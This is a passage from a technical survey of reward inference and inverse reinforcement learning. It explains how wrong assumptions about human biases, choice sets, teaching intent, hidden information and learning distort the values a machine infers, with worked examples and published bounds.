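For each action, the update adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows, averages this sum over the possible next states $s'$, and then picks the action with the highest average. A rational person uses the true probabilities $P$, the true rewards $r$ and the correct discount factor $\gamma$, while a biased person uses something else in place of one of them.

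The illusion of control changes the probabilities. The person replaces $P$ with

$$P^{n}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)^n}{\sum_{s''} P(s'' \mid s,a)^n}.$$

At $n = 1$ nothing changes. At $n = 2$ an action that works 80 percent of the time seems to work 94 percent, and as $n$ grows the person acts as if chance played no part. Values of $n$ below 1 make the possible outcomes look more equally likely.

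Optimism also changes the probabilities, but according to how good each outcome is:

$$P^{\omega}(s' \mid s,a) \propto P(s' \mid s,a)\, \exp\!\bigl(\omega\,[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')]\bigr).$$

A positive $\omega$ makes the modeled agent optimistic, so good outcomes seem likelier to it than they are, and a negative $\omega$ makes it pessimistic. With $\omega$ at 3.16, the agent treats a fair coin toss between outcomes worth 1 and 0 as a 96 percent chance of the better outcome.

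Myopia comes in two forms. One lowers $\gamma$, which discounts later rewards more heavily. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90 percent of its weight at the correct value of 0.99, but only 0.1 percent at 0.5. The other runs the update only $h$ times, so the person gives full weight to rewards within $h$ steps and ignores later ones.

| Other bias | Part of the update that changes | New form |
|---|---|---|
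| Random noise (Boltzmann) | Taking the best action | An average over actions that favours better ones, more strongly as $\beta$ grows |
| Loss aversion and insensitivity to scale | Reward | $\log(1+r)$ for gains, $-c\,\log(1+\lvert r\rvert)$ for losses |
| Caring about peaks more than duration | Adding present and future | The larger of $r$ and $(1-\alpha)r + \alpha V_i(s')$ |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounting | $\dfrac{r + V_i(s')}{1 + kV_i(s')}$ |

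The entry for hyperbolic discounting divides by an amount that grows with the value of what is to come, whereas the formula that Evans and colleagues use divides by an amount that grows with delay. The entry also has no separate setting for whether people foresee their own impatience. A designer who has named a bias must therefore still choose among several formulas, which may imply different utilities.

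Chan and colleagues tested these biases only on simulated people because researchers cannot assign biases to volunteers, who bring a mixture of their own, some of which nobody has described yet. Researchers also cannot look up a volunteer's reward function. They could ask for it, but to trust the answer they would have to assume something about the biases that affect what people say.

They therefore generated 20 small decision problems at random. Each had ten states and two actions, and each action led to one of two possible next states. Three of the states gave rewards, and each reward could take one of four sizes, making 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person with a known bias and a known reward function acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The observer then applied Bayes' rule exactly, so any error came from the behaviour or from the observer's model of it.

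The score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer finally gives to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer who gives all 64 reward functions equal probability scores about 4.16. An observer who becomes convinced of a wrong one, and gives the true one a probability of one in a thousand, scores 6.9, which is worse than giving them all equal probability.

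### When mistakes reveal more than good decisions

In the first experiments, the observer knew exactly which bias the person had and how strong it was. With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except the one for losses and scale had some setting at which the observer learned more than it did from a rational person. Chan and colleagues had expected it to learn most from rational people. It learned most from optimism at $\omega = 3.16$, followed by the control parameter at $n = 0.1$ and Boltzmann noise at $\beta = 10$.

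The comparison used the best setting for each bias, and many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. When $n$ is 0.1, a person sees the possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, which is the opposite of an illusion of control. So the experiment shows that some departures from rationality are informative, but it doesn't show that people's actual biases are.

Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's reward function than rational behaviour, because a rational person may do the same thing under many different reward functions. In a simulated driving task, a car has to merge into a lane between two others, and an observer must work out which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight. Drivers who plan only three or five steps ahead swerve off the road to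 overtake if they care enough about speed, and merge otherwise. The observer's log loss was 0.69 for the three-step driver and 1.383 for the seven-step driver. Spreading belief evenly over the four weights scores 1.386, so the observer learned almost nothing from the seven-step driver.

A second inference method, which practitioners could use in larger problems, gave a similar result. The reward weights it recovered matched the true ones almost perfectly for the three-step driver (cosine similarity 0.999) and poorly for the seven-step driver (0.350). But the researchers started its search at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck, which wouldn't be possible with a real driver, whose true weights are unknown.

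The paper also proves that the difference can be as large as one likes. Offer a person an action with a positive reward $\theta$ and another with a reward of 0. A rational person always takes the first, so the observer never learns how big $\theta$ is. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\theta}},$$

which is different for every $\theta$. The observer can read the reward off the frequency of mistakes, but only if they already know $\beta$, since the choices alone fix only the product $\beta\theta$. The extra information in the mistakes is available only to an observer who knows how the person makes them.

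Chan and colleagues argue that the extra information about the reward matters when conditions change, for instance when a robot moves differently from the person it learned from. If good drivers merge in the same way however much they care about speed, a machine in the same situation can merge without knowing the weight they put on it. But Chan and colleagues construct a case where doing well under a range of new conditions requires the exact value of $\theta$, which a rational person's behaviour does not reveal. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, so that the designer knows what form their bias takes.

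### When the observer has the wrong bias

Chan and colleagues then had the observer wrongly assume that the simulated people, who still had their biases, were Boltzmann-rational with $\beta$ at 10. This made the observer's inferences far worse than any of the biases did when the observer modelled them correctly. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. The error was also large in the driving task.

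A small grid world with two rewards shows how this happens. A short-sighted person walks to the reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far ahead for them to consider. An observer who assumes noisy rationality thinks the person considered both, and concludes that the bottom reward cannot be much smaller than the top one. If the top reward is in fact much larger, each further walk to the bottom makes the observer more confident in this false conclusion.

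The paper also tested observers with only an approximate model of the person. When the observer assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, inference was in many cases much better than under the Boltzmann assumption. Sometimes assuming a similar type of bias also helped. For example, someone who plans a fixed number of steps ahead and someone who discounts the future steeply are both myopic, and an observer who mistook one for the other still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

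*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites this work as a reason to model biases explicitly when learning rewards from human feedback. The simulations support that advice for people who have one bias from the designer's list and follow its formula exactly. They don't show what happens when the true bias is missing from the list or when several biases act together, as is normal for real people. Chan and colleagues also say that getting the benefits of informative mistakes requires a precise model rather than a roughly right one. There is less evidence from real behaviour, though *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) derives a bias from human demonstrations and tests inference with it.

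### Attention, with the reward given

Newer work takes the form of the error from cognitive science. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, start from a theory on which people plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings. A driver who wants to overtake thinks about the car ahead and the car in the next lane, and ignores one parked by the roadside. On this theory the driver picks a set of objects $C$ to think about, and the set is better if it leads to a good plan and contains few objects. The probability of picking $C$ in situation $s$ is

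$$\pi_\lambda(C \mid s) \propto \exp\bigl(V(s,\pi_C) - |C| + H_\lambda(s,C)\bigr).$$

Here $V(s,\pi_C)$ is how well the driver would actually do with a plan that accounts only for the objects in $C$, and $|C|$ is the number of those objects. The last term, $H_\lambda$, represents the driver's habits of attention. It adds up a weight $\lambda$ for each kind of object, so a driver with a negative weight for ice tends to overlook it. Somebody who learned to drive in North Dakota might have a higher weight for ice than somebody from southern California.

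The method estimates these weights and takes the reward function as known, which reverses the usual task of inverse reinforcement learning. In a simple grid version, a driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. Driving on ice carries no penalty, but the car slips sideways 40 percent of the time. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random attention weights and tried to recover the weights from their driving. This worked well for ice and cones and less well for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that the simulated drivers attended to parked cars whatever their weights, so their driving gave little information about the weight for parked cars.

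The researchers also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain the same driving without modeling attention. They simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice, then fitted a model of a driver who sees everything but acts somewhat randomly, may discount the future differently and may receive a bonus for driving on ice. Even the best fit was poor. The simulated driver crossed two particular ice patches about equally often, but the fitted one mostly avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

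Here the data were evidence against a wrong error model. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer may combine any planner with any reward. The observer here had to assume an almost rational planner and could adjust the reward only through a bonus for ice. Such restrictions make an error model testable, but the reliability of the test depends on whether the restrictions are accurate.

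Banerjee and colleagues tried the method on realistic traffic, using ten scenes from recorded drives published by Waymo, the self-driving car company. They simulated 215 drivers, each with three attention weights that depended on where other vehicles were and how they were moving. About 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough to recover the weights reliably. The other vehicles followed the paths of real traffic, but each simulated driver attended to a single vehicle chosen at the start of a scene. The researchers say they still need to test the method on human behaviour.

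The model also holds a driver's habits fixed, although it explains them as the result of experience, which drivers keep gaining. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models a learner that changes over time, but it covers a different kind of error.

It is reasonable to assume the reward for driving, because nearly everybody wants to arrive without a crash. Banerjee and colleagues suggest inferring rewards and attention together as a next step. If the reward is given and does not favour ice, a driver who crosses an ice patch when a clear lane was available must have overlooked it or slipped. If the reward must be inferred too, another possible explanation is that the driver enjoys skidding.

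## How does a mistake in the error model become a mistake in the inferred values?

When an observer explains a person's choices with the wrong bias, whatever part of the bias the observer missed ends up in the inferred utilities. The shop shelf shows the arithmetic. Write $\Delta u = u_A - u_B$ for how much better A really is for the person, and $e$ for the push that its place at eye level gives to A, in the same units. The person's choices then follow

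$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,(\Delta u + e).$$

The observer knows $\beta$ but has to assume some value $\hat e$ for the bias. Dividing the log-odds by $\beta$ and subtracting $\hat e$ gives the inferred difference:

$$\widehat{\Delta u} = \Delta u + (e - \hat e).$$

The error in the inferred difference is therefore the true bias minus the assumed bias.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1, B is really better than A by half a unit, and the shelf pushes the person towards A by one unit. The log-odds of picking A are then 0.5, so the person picks A 62 percent of the time. The values an observer infers from these choices depend on the bias the observer assumes.

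| Assumed bias | Inferred advantage of A | Most that a machine would give up to get B instead of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | Nothing, because it prefers A |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 (correct) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

All four assumptions predict that the person will pick A 62 percent of the time, so they fit the data equally well. An observer who accounts for more than half of the bias gets the sign right here. In general, the sign comes out wrong when the leftover bias is larger than the true difference and points the other way, so mistakes are easiest to make when the options are close in value. But an observer with the right sign can still do harm. For example, a machine that assumes a bias of 1.5 would give up 0.7 units for an improvement worth 0.5.

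A wrong $\beta$ can lead the observer to infer the wrong preference even when the estimate of the bias is correct. If the observer assumes $\beta$ is 0.4 when it is really 1, dividing the log-odds of 0.5 by 0.4 gives 1.25. Subtracting the correct bias of 1 leaves +0.25, so A looks better again. $\beta$ only set the units of a single comparison when there was no bias, but with a bias it also affects which option seems better.

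Watching the person for longer makes the observer more confident but not more accurate. After 100 choices, an observer who assumes no bias would typically put A's advantage between about 0.1 and 0.9, with 95 percent confidence. After 10,000 choices, the range would be about 0.46 to 0.54. The true value of −0.5 lies outside both ranges, but the observer gets no warning of this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this kind of failure behavioural misspecification, and notes that the reward implied by the assumed model is still well defined, though it need not be the person's own.

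### What the person could do, knew and planned

Besides misjudging a person's biases, an observer can make wrong assumptions about their available actions, information and long-term plans. In the 2017 post *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans describe how these mistakes also lead the observer to infer the wrong values.

An observer who wrongly thinks a person could have done something may conclude that the person strongly prefers not to do it. For example, a commuter who takes the bus because they can't drive will seem to strongly prefer it to driving. It is also hard to say what counts as an action. Suppose a video shows somebody attacking a pilot, who hits back by reflex. If the software that labels the video records the blow as an action, the observer will treat it as evidence of what the pilot values. Steinhardt and Evans point out that the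 observer can't learn from the video whether the label is right, because the mental process behind the blow is not visible.

In their example of a mistake about information, a person walks to a cafe that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew this has to find another reason for the trip, and may infer that they like going for walks. Similarly, somebody who keeps forgetting their passwords may seem to want to reset them.

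Plans are harder to interpret because the payoff comes later than the actions. In Steinhardt and Evans's procrastination example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1 unit, finishing brings a reward $R$, and each day of delay reduces the reward slightly. Alice waits until the last day, but a perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day if $R$ justified the work, and otherwise never.

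Steinhardt and Evans inferred $R$ with two models, holding the cost of work fixed. One assumed that Alice acts optimally apart from random noise of unknown strength. After she had waited six days, this model gave a very high probability that she cared too little about the task to justify the work. The other model allowed that she might discount hyperbolically, like the Alice who went into the donut store, and it never gave that conclusion a high probability.

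When Alice does the task, the estimate of $R$ under the optimal model returns to roughly where it started. A noiseless optimal agent would either do the task early or not do it at all, so under this model all nine days can only be very noisy behaviour, which reveals little about her values. The timing matters because a machine meant to help her might clear the task from her calendar if it acted on the sixth day.

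### Options the person never considered

A choice is evidence of a preference only over the alternatives that the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a robot is wrong about these alternatives, which they call the choice set. The sum in the Boltzmann formula runs over the choice set, but the robot never sees this set, so it has to assume which options are in it.

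In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, and the other is cheaper, plainer and contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Repeated purchases make this mistake worse. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the robot considers two possibilities: the flashy pack is better by one unit, or the plain one is. Each purchase of the flashy pack then multiplies the odds that it is better by about 2.7, and ten purchases multiply them by about 22,000. But if the shopper never noticed the plain pack, buying the flashy one had probability 1 under either possibility, so the ten purchases are no evidence about which is better. In the equation for the shelf, never noticing an option is equivalent to having an unlimited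 bias towards the others.

Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which routes a person considered, using small simulated grids with a goal in one corner and lava along the way. They gave a simulated person and a robot different sets of routes. The person demonstrated the best route in their own set, and the robot inferred a reward function from that demonstration and used it to choose its actions. Regret was the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real choice set.

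The median regret was zero for every type of mistake, because the robot often behaved the same way despite its mistaken beliefs, but the means differed a lot. In cases like the peanuts, where the robot's set contained everything the person had considered plus a better option they had missed, the mean regret was 0.23. When the robot's set also left out something the person had considered, the mean rose to 2.06, and the largest regret was 24.7. There were only 24 cases of each type, and a few extreme ones account for much of the 2.06 mean.

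In the extreme cases, the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. One simulated person, who disliked long journeys and lava, could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot left the worse route out of the set of routes it assumed the person could choose from, and included several shorter routes with less lava. The person's choice was the longest route in that set and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that they wanted long journeys and lava.

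Some mistakes did no harm on average. When both sets contained the best route, mean regret was 0.04 for robots that assumed too few options and −0.04 for robots that assumed too many. Freedman and colleagues prove that such effects cancel if the person would choose the same option from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one or the one the robot assumes. Swapping the sets then turns any loss into an equal gain. Gains are possible because a robot that knows the correct set is still unsure of the reward, and a false assumption can by luck bring its estimate closer to the truth.

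Real people don't overlook options at random, though. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because the word "goal" suggested that a route should end there. They missed the route that avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed they had considered and rejected this route, so it inferred a badly wrong reward function and had a regret of 0.67.

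Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes it less likely that the inferred values will be the opposite of the true ones. This seems sensible for their grids, but a designer who follows the advice in a shop will list every pack on the shelves and so make the mistake about the peanuts.

### People who are trying to teach

People may also act differently because they know a machine is learning from them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if they just pursue their objective, and pedagogic if they choose actions to teach the robot that objective. A robot can interpret the same action as literal or pedagogic.

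In their example, a robot knows that walking on pavement is fine and has to learn whether walking on grass is too. If grass is fine, a literal person is equally likely to take either path, while a pedagogic one always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts with even odds and sees the person walk on the pavement, its conclusion depends on which kind of person it assumes they are. If it assumes they are literal, Bayes' rule gives a probability of two thirds that grass is forbidden. If it assumes they are teaching, it becomes certain. When the person is actually literal and grass is fine, they will take the pavement half the time, and a robot that expects teaching will then be certain, wrongly, that grass is forbidden.

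The opposite mistake is milder. A robot that takes a teacher literally is only two thirds sure that grass is forbidden when it should be certain, but it leans the right way. Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking holds whenever the person and the robot share the same payoff $U$:

$$U(\text{teacher}, \text{literal robot}) \ge U(\text{literal person}, \text{literal robot}) \ge U(\text{literal person}, \text{pedagogic robot}).$$

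The first inequality holds because teaching, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as ordinary behaviour does. The second holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

They then used demonstrations from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route, and others also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their route. The literal robot inferred more accurately which colours were safe, even from participants who were trying to teach, although the difference for this group was not statistically significant.

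Part of the reason was that not everyone who had been asked to teach did so. The pedagogic model described only 70 percent of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90 percent, which was still higher than the literal robot's. The remaining gap must come from other differences between real teachers and the model, which nobody had identified.

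### Better predictions, worse inferences

The pedagogic model predicted the teachers' actions better than the literal model did, but the robot that used it inferred their objectives no better. Milli and Dragan also tried a mixture of the two models, which predicted the actions better still but did not improve the inferences.

They prove with a small example that a model can be better at prediction and worse at inference. Suppose there are two possible goals and three kinds of behaviour, X, Y and Z. Of three demonstrations by people with goal 1, two are X and one is Y. Of six by people with goal 2, two are Y and four are Z. An accurate model matches these proportions. An inaccurate one reverses those for goal 2, making Y twice as common as Z, and the data are a quarter as likely under it.

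Both models identify the goal with certainty from X or Z, so their inferences differ only after Y. With even prior odds, the accurate model then gives the two goals equal probability. The inaccurate model gives goal 2 a probability of two thirds, which is better because two of the three people who did Y had goal 2.

The prior is also wrong, because six of the nine demonstrations came from people with goal 2, and the inaccurate error model happens to make up for this. With a correct prior, the accurate model would infer the goals better as well, so the example doesn't count against having a correct model. It shows that a designer whose assumptions are all somewhat wrong can't tell which error model infers values best by checking which one predicts best.

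Steinhardt and Evans reach a similar conclusion for longer plans. In their example, a person spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who understands the plan could predict all 100, but small errors, such as expecting two days off that the person doesn't take, would lower the score to 98. Choosing the model with the better score would then mean choosing the false account of what the person wants.

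A person's goals might make little difference to most of their daily actions, so the right account of those goals might not predict the actions best. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect otherwise, because the right account can also predict how the person works, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam. But they give a precedent from language modelling. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, and researchers expected models with such a structure to predict text better. Simpler models that treated text as a sequence of words did better, because the tree structure mattered only in fairly rare cases.

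### Reasons missing from the record

The observer may also know less than the person did. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who choose between two treatments. Treatment A is better for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for the rest. The doctors choose correctly every time, but the dataset leaves out blood pressure.

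In this dataset, doctors choose B three times out of four for patients who look alike. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ would infer that B is better by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 units, for every patient, and that the doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. A machine that maximised the inferred reward would correct these supposed mistakes by giving B to every patient, and a quarter of the patients would get the wrong treatment.

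Economists who estimate preferences from behaviour usually agree with the doctors. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that they treat each choice as the best one for the person at the time, and attribute the apparent randomness to factors that the person saw but the analyst didn't. With suitable assumptions about these hidden factors, this produces the same Boltzmann formula, but a larger $\beta$ now means that the hidden factors vary less.

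The two interpretations give opposite advice about the person who picks A 73 percent of the time. Let $\beta$ be 1 and the average advantage of A be one unit, with B worth zero. If the choices of B are mistakes, the person gets 0.73 on average, and a machine that always chose A would raise this to 1. If the person picks B when they have a hidden reason to, leaving the choice to them is worth

$$\ln(e^{1} + e^{0}) \approx 1.31$$

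on average, and always choosing A would lower this to 1.

Benac and colleagues developed a method to estimate how much information might be missing. It fits an ordinary reward function to the record, then adjusts the reward separately for each patient by just enough to make the doctors' actions look close to optimal. In a simulated navigation task, the average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact decided which way the agent turned, and 2.7 when there were two independent hidden facts.

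Benac and colleagues also applied the method to records of how intensive care doctors treated low blood pressure. The ordinary reward function matched 63 percent of the doctors' actions when it used everything in the record, and the adjustments raised this to 89 percent. When the researchers hid everything except the time, the adjustments had to be more than twice as large, which suggests that their size tracks missing information. But the better match doesn't show that the doctors were right, because an adjustment made for each patient can absorb a doctor's real mistakes as easily as their hidden reasons. The researchers say that they assume the doctors are experts.

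### People who are still learning

Most methods assume that a person's behaviour reflects settled preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of a film service user who tries a range of genres before finding out that they like thrillers most. An observer who ignores the fact that the user is still learning counts the early experiments as preferences.

Suppose the user watches ten films in each of four genres, and then 60 more: 54 thrillers and two from each of the other genres. With $\beta$ at 1, the later choices imply that the user prefers thrillers to any other genre by $\ln(54/2)$, or about 3.3 units. An observer who counts all 100 films gets $\ln(64/12)$, or about 1.7, and so underestimates the preference by about half.

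More data helps in this case. After another 900 films in the same proportions, the estimate would be about 3.0. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives an error bound for the general case of Boltzmann learners. If an observer keeps a running average of the person's choices, the observer's average error shrinks over time, provided that the person's own estimates approach the truth quickly enough and that no option becomes vanishingly rare.

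The guarantee applies only after the person has tried every option at least once. It also fails for someone whose beliefs stop improving, such as a viewer who gives up on documentaries after a single bad one.

### Which data would expose the mistake

Swapping the two products on the shelf would expose the error in the opening example. With B at eye level, the bias favors B, so the log-odds of choosing A fall to −1.5 and the person picks A only 18 percent of the time. An observer who assumed no bias would still predict 62 percent. The average of the two log-odds, 0.5 and −1.5, is −0.5, which is the true difference.

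This works because the swap reverses the bias without changing the products' value, and because the observer knows this. If advertising had created the bias towards A, it would persist wherever A was shelved, so rearranging the shop would not reveal it.

The observer discovers other mistakes in the same way, by seeing a situation in which the false account and the true one predict different actions. Someone who wants coffee will stop walking to the cafe once they hear it has closed, but someone who likes the walk may keep going. A shopper who sees both packs of peanuts side by side may switch. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the person with 99 days of boring work will take it, while an observer who thinks the person enjoys the work will expect them to carry on.

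A single observation can sometimes reveal the mistake. If a person does something the robot thought they couldn't do, the robot must be wrong about the person's choice set, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it fall back on some safe behaviour. But many error models include random noise, which gives every available action some probability, so no available action clearly contradicts them. Alice's work on the ninth day should have counted heavily against the optimal model, but assuming more noise could explain it.

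The inferred values also depend on the kind of data available. Steinhardt and Evans note that most of it consists of brief snapshots of many people, in which two people who act differently may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan. Following one person for longer could distinguish these explanations, but the companies with long records of individuals mostly see only what those people do online, so they may record a student's reading but not the exam.

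Observing people right up to a deadline may still not reveal why they delay. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study a person whose net benefit from completing a task varies randomly from day to day. This person may wait because they are impatient, or because they are patient and hope for a day when the work is easier. Heidhues and Strack prove that if the chance of completing the task never falls as the deadline approaches, any degree of impatience can explain the data, given a suitable distribution of daily benefits. This holds whether people fully foresee their own impatience or don't foresee it at all. Steinhardt and Evans could infer something about Alice's impatience with their second model only because they had specified how burdensome the work was for her each day.

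Observing people in varied environments can remove some uncertainty about their values, but the inference still depends on the error model. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses the conditions in which an expert should demonstrate a task, for example by changing the friction of the objects a robot has to move. As few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the usual ambiguity in the reward, and the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. Its guarantees assume that the expert is Boltzmann-rational with a known $\beta$. If the expert falls short of that behaviour, the guarantees hold only with an added error proportional to the shortfall.

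For some mistakes, no change of environment would help. Steinhardt and Evans give a harder version of the smoker example, in which Bob would go on smoking even if a treatment could reliably cure him, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts what he will do across a wide range of situations. They argue that standard inverse reinforcement learning would not find his true values even with unlimited data from randomly chosen hypothetical situations. People who conclude that Bob doesn't value smoking rely on their experience of addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans think this kind of insight is hard to turn into formal modeling assumptions.

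## How large can the resulting error be?

In the shop, the error in the inferred utility equaled the part of the bias that the observer missed. If this held in general, a designer could start with a rough error model and expect the inferred values to improve as the model improved over the years. But if a tiny flaw in the error model could ruin the inferred values, improving the model would offer no protection until it was perfect, and nobody expects to write a perfect model.

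Theorists have given both a hopeful and a gloomy answer. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give the hopeful one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They ask whether limiting the error in the behavioural model also limits the error in the inferred reward function, which requires a measure of each.

Suppose the reward function depends on some parameters $\theta$, such as how much a person gets for reaching a goal. If the true parameters are $\theta^*$ and the observer infers $\tilde\theta$, the reward error is the squared distance $\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$. For the error in the model they use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the person's real policy $\pi^*$ with the assumed one, $\tilde\pi$:

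$$D_{KL} = \sum_a \pi^*(a\mid s;\theta^*)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s;\theta^*)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta^*)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two policies agree, and large if the person often does things to which the model assigns almost no probability. Both policies in the formula use the true parameters, so the divergence measures how badly the model would predict the person's actions if it were given the person's real values.

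In the shop, the person picked A 62 percent of the time, but a model that omits the shelf would predict 38 percent, given the true preference for B. The divergence is about 0.12 and the squared reward error is 1. The observer cannot measure this divergence because it depends on the true preference.

### A nearly perfect model with a terrible result

Hong and colleagues first prove a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose policy differs from the model by as little as one likes, in every state and for every reward function. Yet the squared error in the parameters inferred for that person is more than half the largest that the range of candidate parameters allows. The result doesn't rely on unlikely demonstrations, since each observed action is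 the one with the highest probability density under the person's real policy.

To construct this person, Hong and colleagues copy the assumed model and change it only for the true parameters, in very narrow intervals around the actions in the dataset. Inside these intervals, the person's probability density jumps. An observer who knew about the jumps would take the demonstrations as evidence for the true parameters, while an observer who relies on the assumed model can infer parameters far from the true ones. The divergence between the person and the assumed model is small because the intervals are narrow.

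In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers bring more reward if $\theta$ is near 0, and high numbers do if $\theta$ is near 1. An observer tries to infer $\theta$ from the person's choice, assuming the person is Boltzmann-rational. The person's $\theta is actually near 0, and they fit this model except that they are a billion times more likely to pick numbers extremely close to 1 than it implies. The observer sees them pick 1 and infers that $\theta$ is near 1.

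If the fixation covers only numbers within a trillionth of 1, this person picks one of them about six times in 10,000, and the divergence is about 0.01. So the dataset consists of something the person hardly ever does. It still has a high likelihood because a probability density can be very high on an interval so narrow that its total probability is small. In a long record of this person's choices, the few picks this close to 1 would barely affect the estimate.

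Hong and colleagues therefore think the result is unlikely to matter in practice. The result rules out any guarantee that covers every possible person and every dataset, but it gives no reason to think ordinary biases are this harmful.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues' positive result assumes strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards at a rate of at least some constant $c$. Roughly, once raising a parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. They find this assumption natural, since someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will never switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding.

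Under this assumption, the expected reward error is at most proportional to the divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,[D_{KL}].$$

The left side averages over datasets drawn from the person's real policy, which excludes datasets made up of rare fixations. The right side averages over the states the person visits, so the model may be wrong about situations that rarely arise.

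The bound is easiest to explain when the observer has unlimited data. The observer then chooses the parameters under which the assumed model gives the person's actions the highest average log-probability. The true parameters score lower, but by no more than the divergence, because no model can predict the person better than their own policy does. Log-concavity makes the score fall by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}d^2$ at a distance $d$ from its peak. If the true parameters are a distance $d$ from the inferred ones, $\tfrac{c}{2}d^2$ is therefore at most the divergence.

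In the shop example, if utility differences can range from −1 to 1, $c$ is about 0.1 and the bound allows a squared error of up to 2.3. The actual squared error is 1, which is within the bound but large enough to reverse the shopper's preference. Because the bound applies to the squared error, a designer who wants to cut the maximum distance between the inferred and true parameters to a tenth has to cut the divergence to a hundredth.

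The constant $c$ can be tiny when one option is much better than the other, even if the person wasn't designed to fool the observer. If A is better than B by 10 units and $\beta$ is 1, a Boltzmann-rational person would pick B about once in 22,000 choices. If a real person presses the wrong button once in 1,000 choices, the divergence is only 0.002, but the observer infers an advantage of 6.9 units instead of 10.

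The button-presser also violates the log-concavity assumption. As A gets better, the log-probability of B falls steeply and then levels off once only accidental presses remain, so it curves upwards where the assumption requires it to curve downwards. Hong and colleagues give a different counterexample, a small grid in which moving up is the best action when $\theta$ is low or high, but not in between. They warn that a designer who relies on the bound when the assumption fails could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

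### Putting numbers into the bound

Hong and colleagues also work out how much divergence particular biases can cause. Suppose the person is wrong about how likely the results of their actions are, as in the illusion of control. Let $\Delta_P$ be the largest total difference, for any action, between the probabilities that the person believes in and those that the observer assumes. With $|A|$ actions, rewards of size at most $R_{\max}$ and a discount factor $\gamma$,

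$$\mathbb{E}_s[D_{KL}] \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P.$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)^2$ appears because a mistake about the next state changes the value of everything that follows, and the person repeats the mistake at every later step.

With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a $\Delta_P$ of 0.1 (meaning that the person misplaces five percentage points of probability), the bound on the divergence is 80. An observer who assumed that the person picked among the four actions at random would have a divergence of at most $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. The bound is tighter than this only when $\Delta_P$ is below about 0.0017, which means that the probabilities are right to within a tenth of a percentage point. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound would be a hundred times larger.

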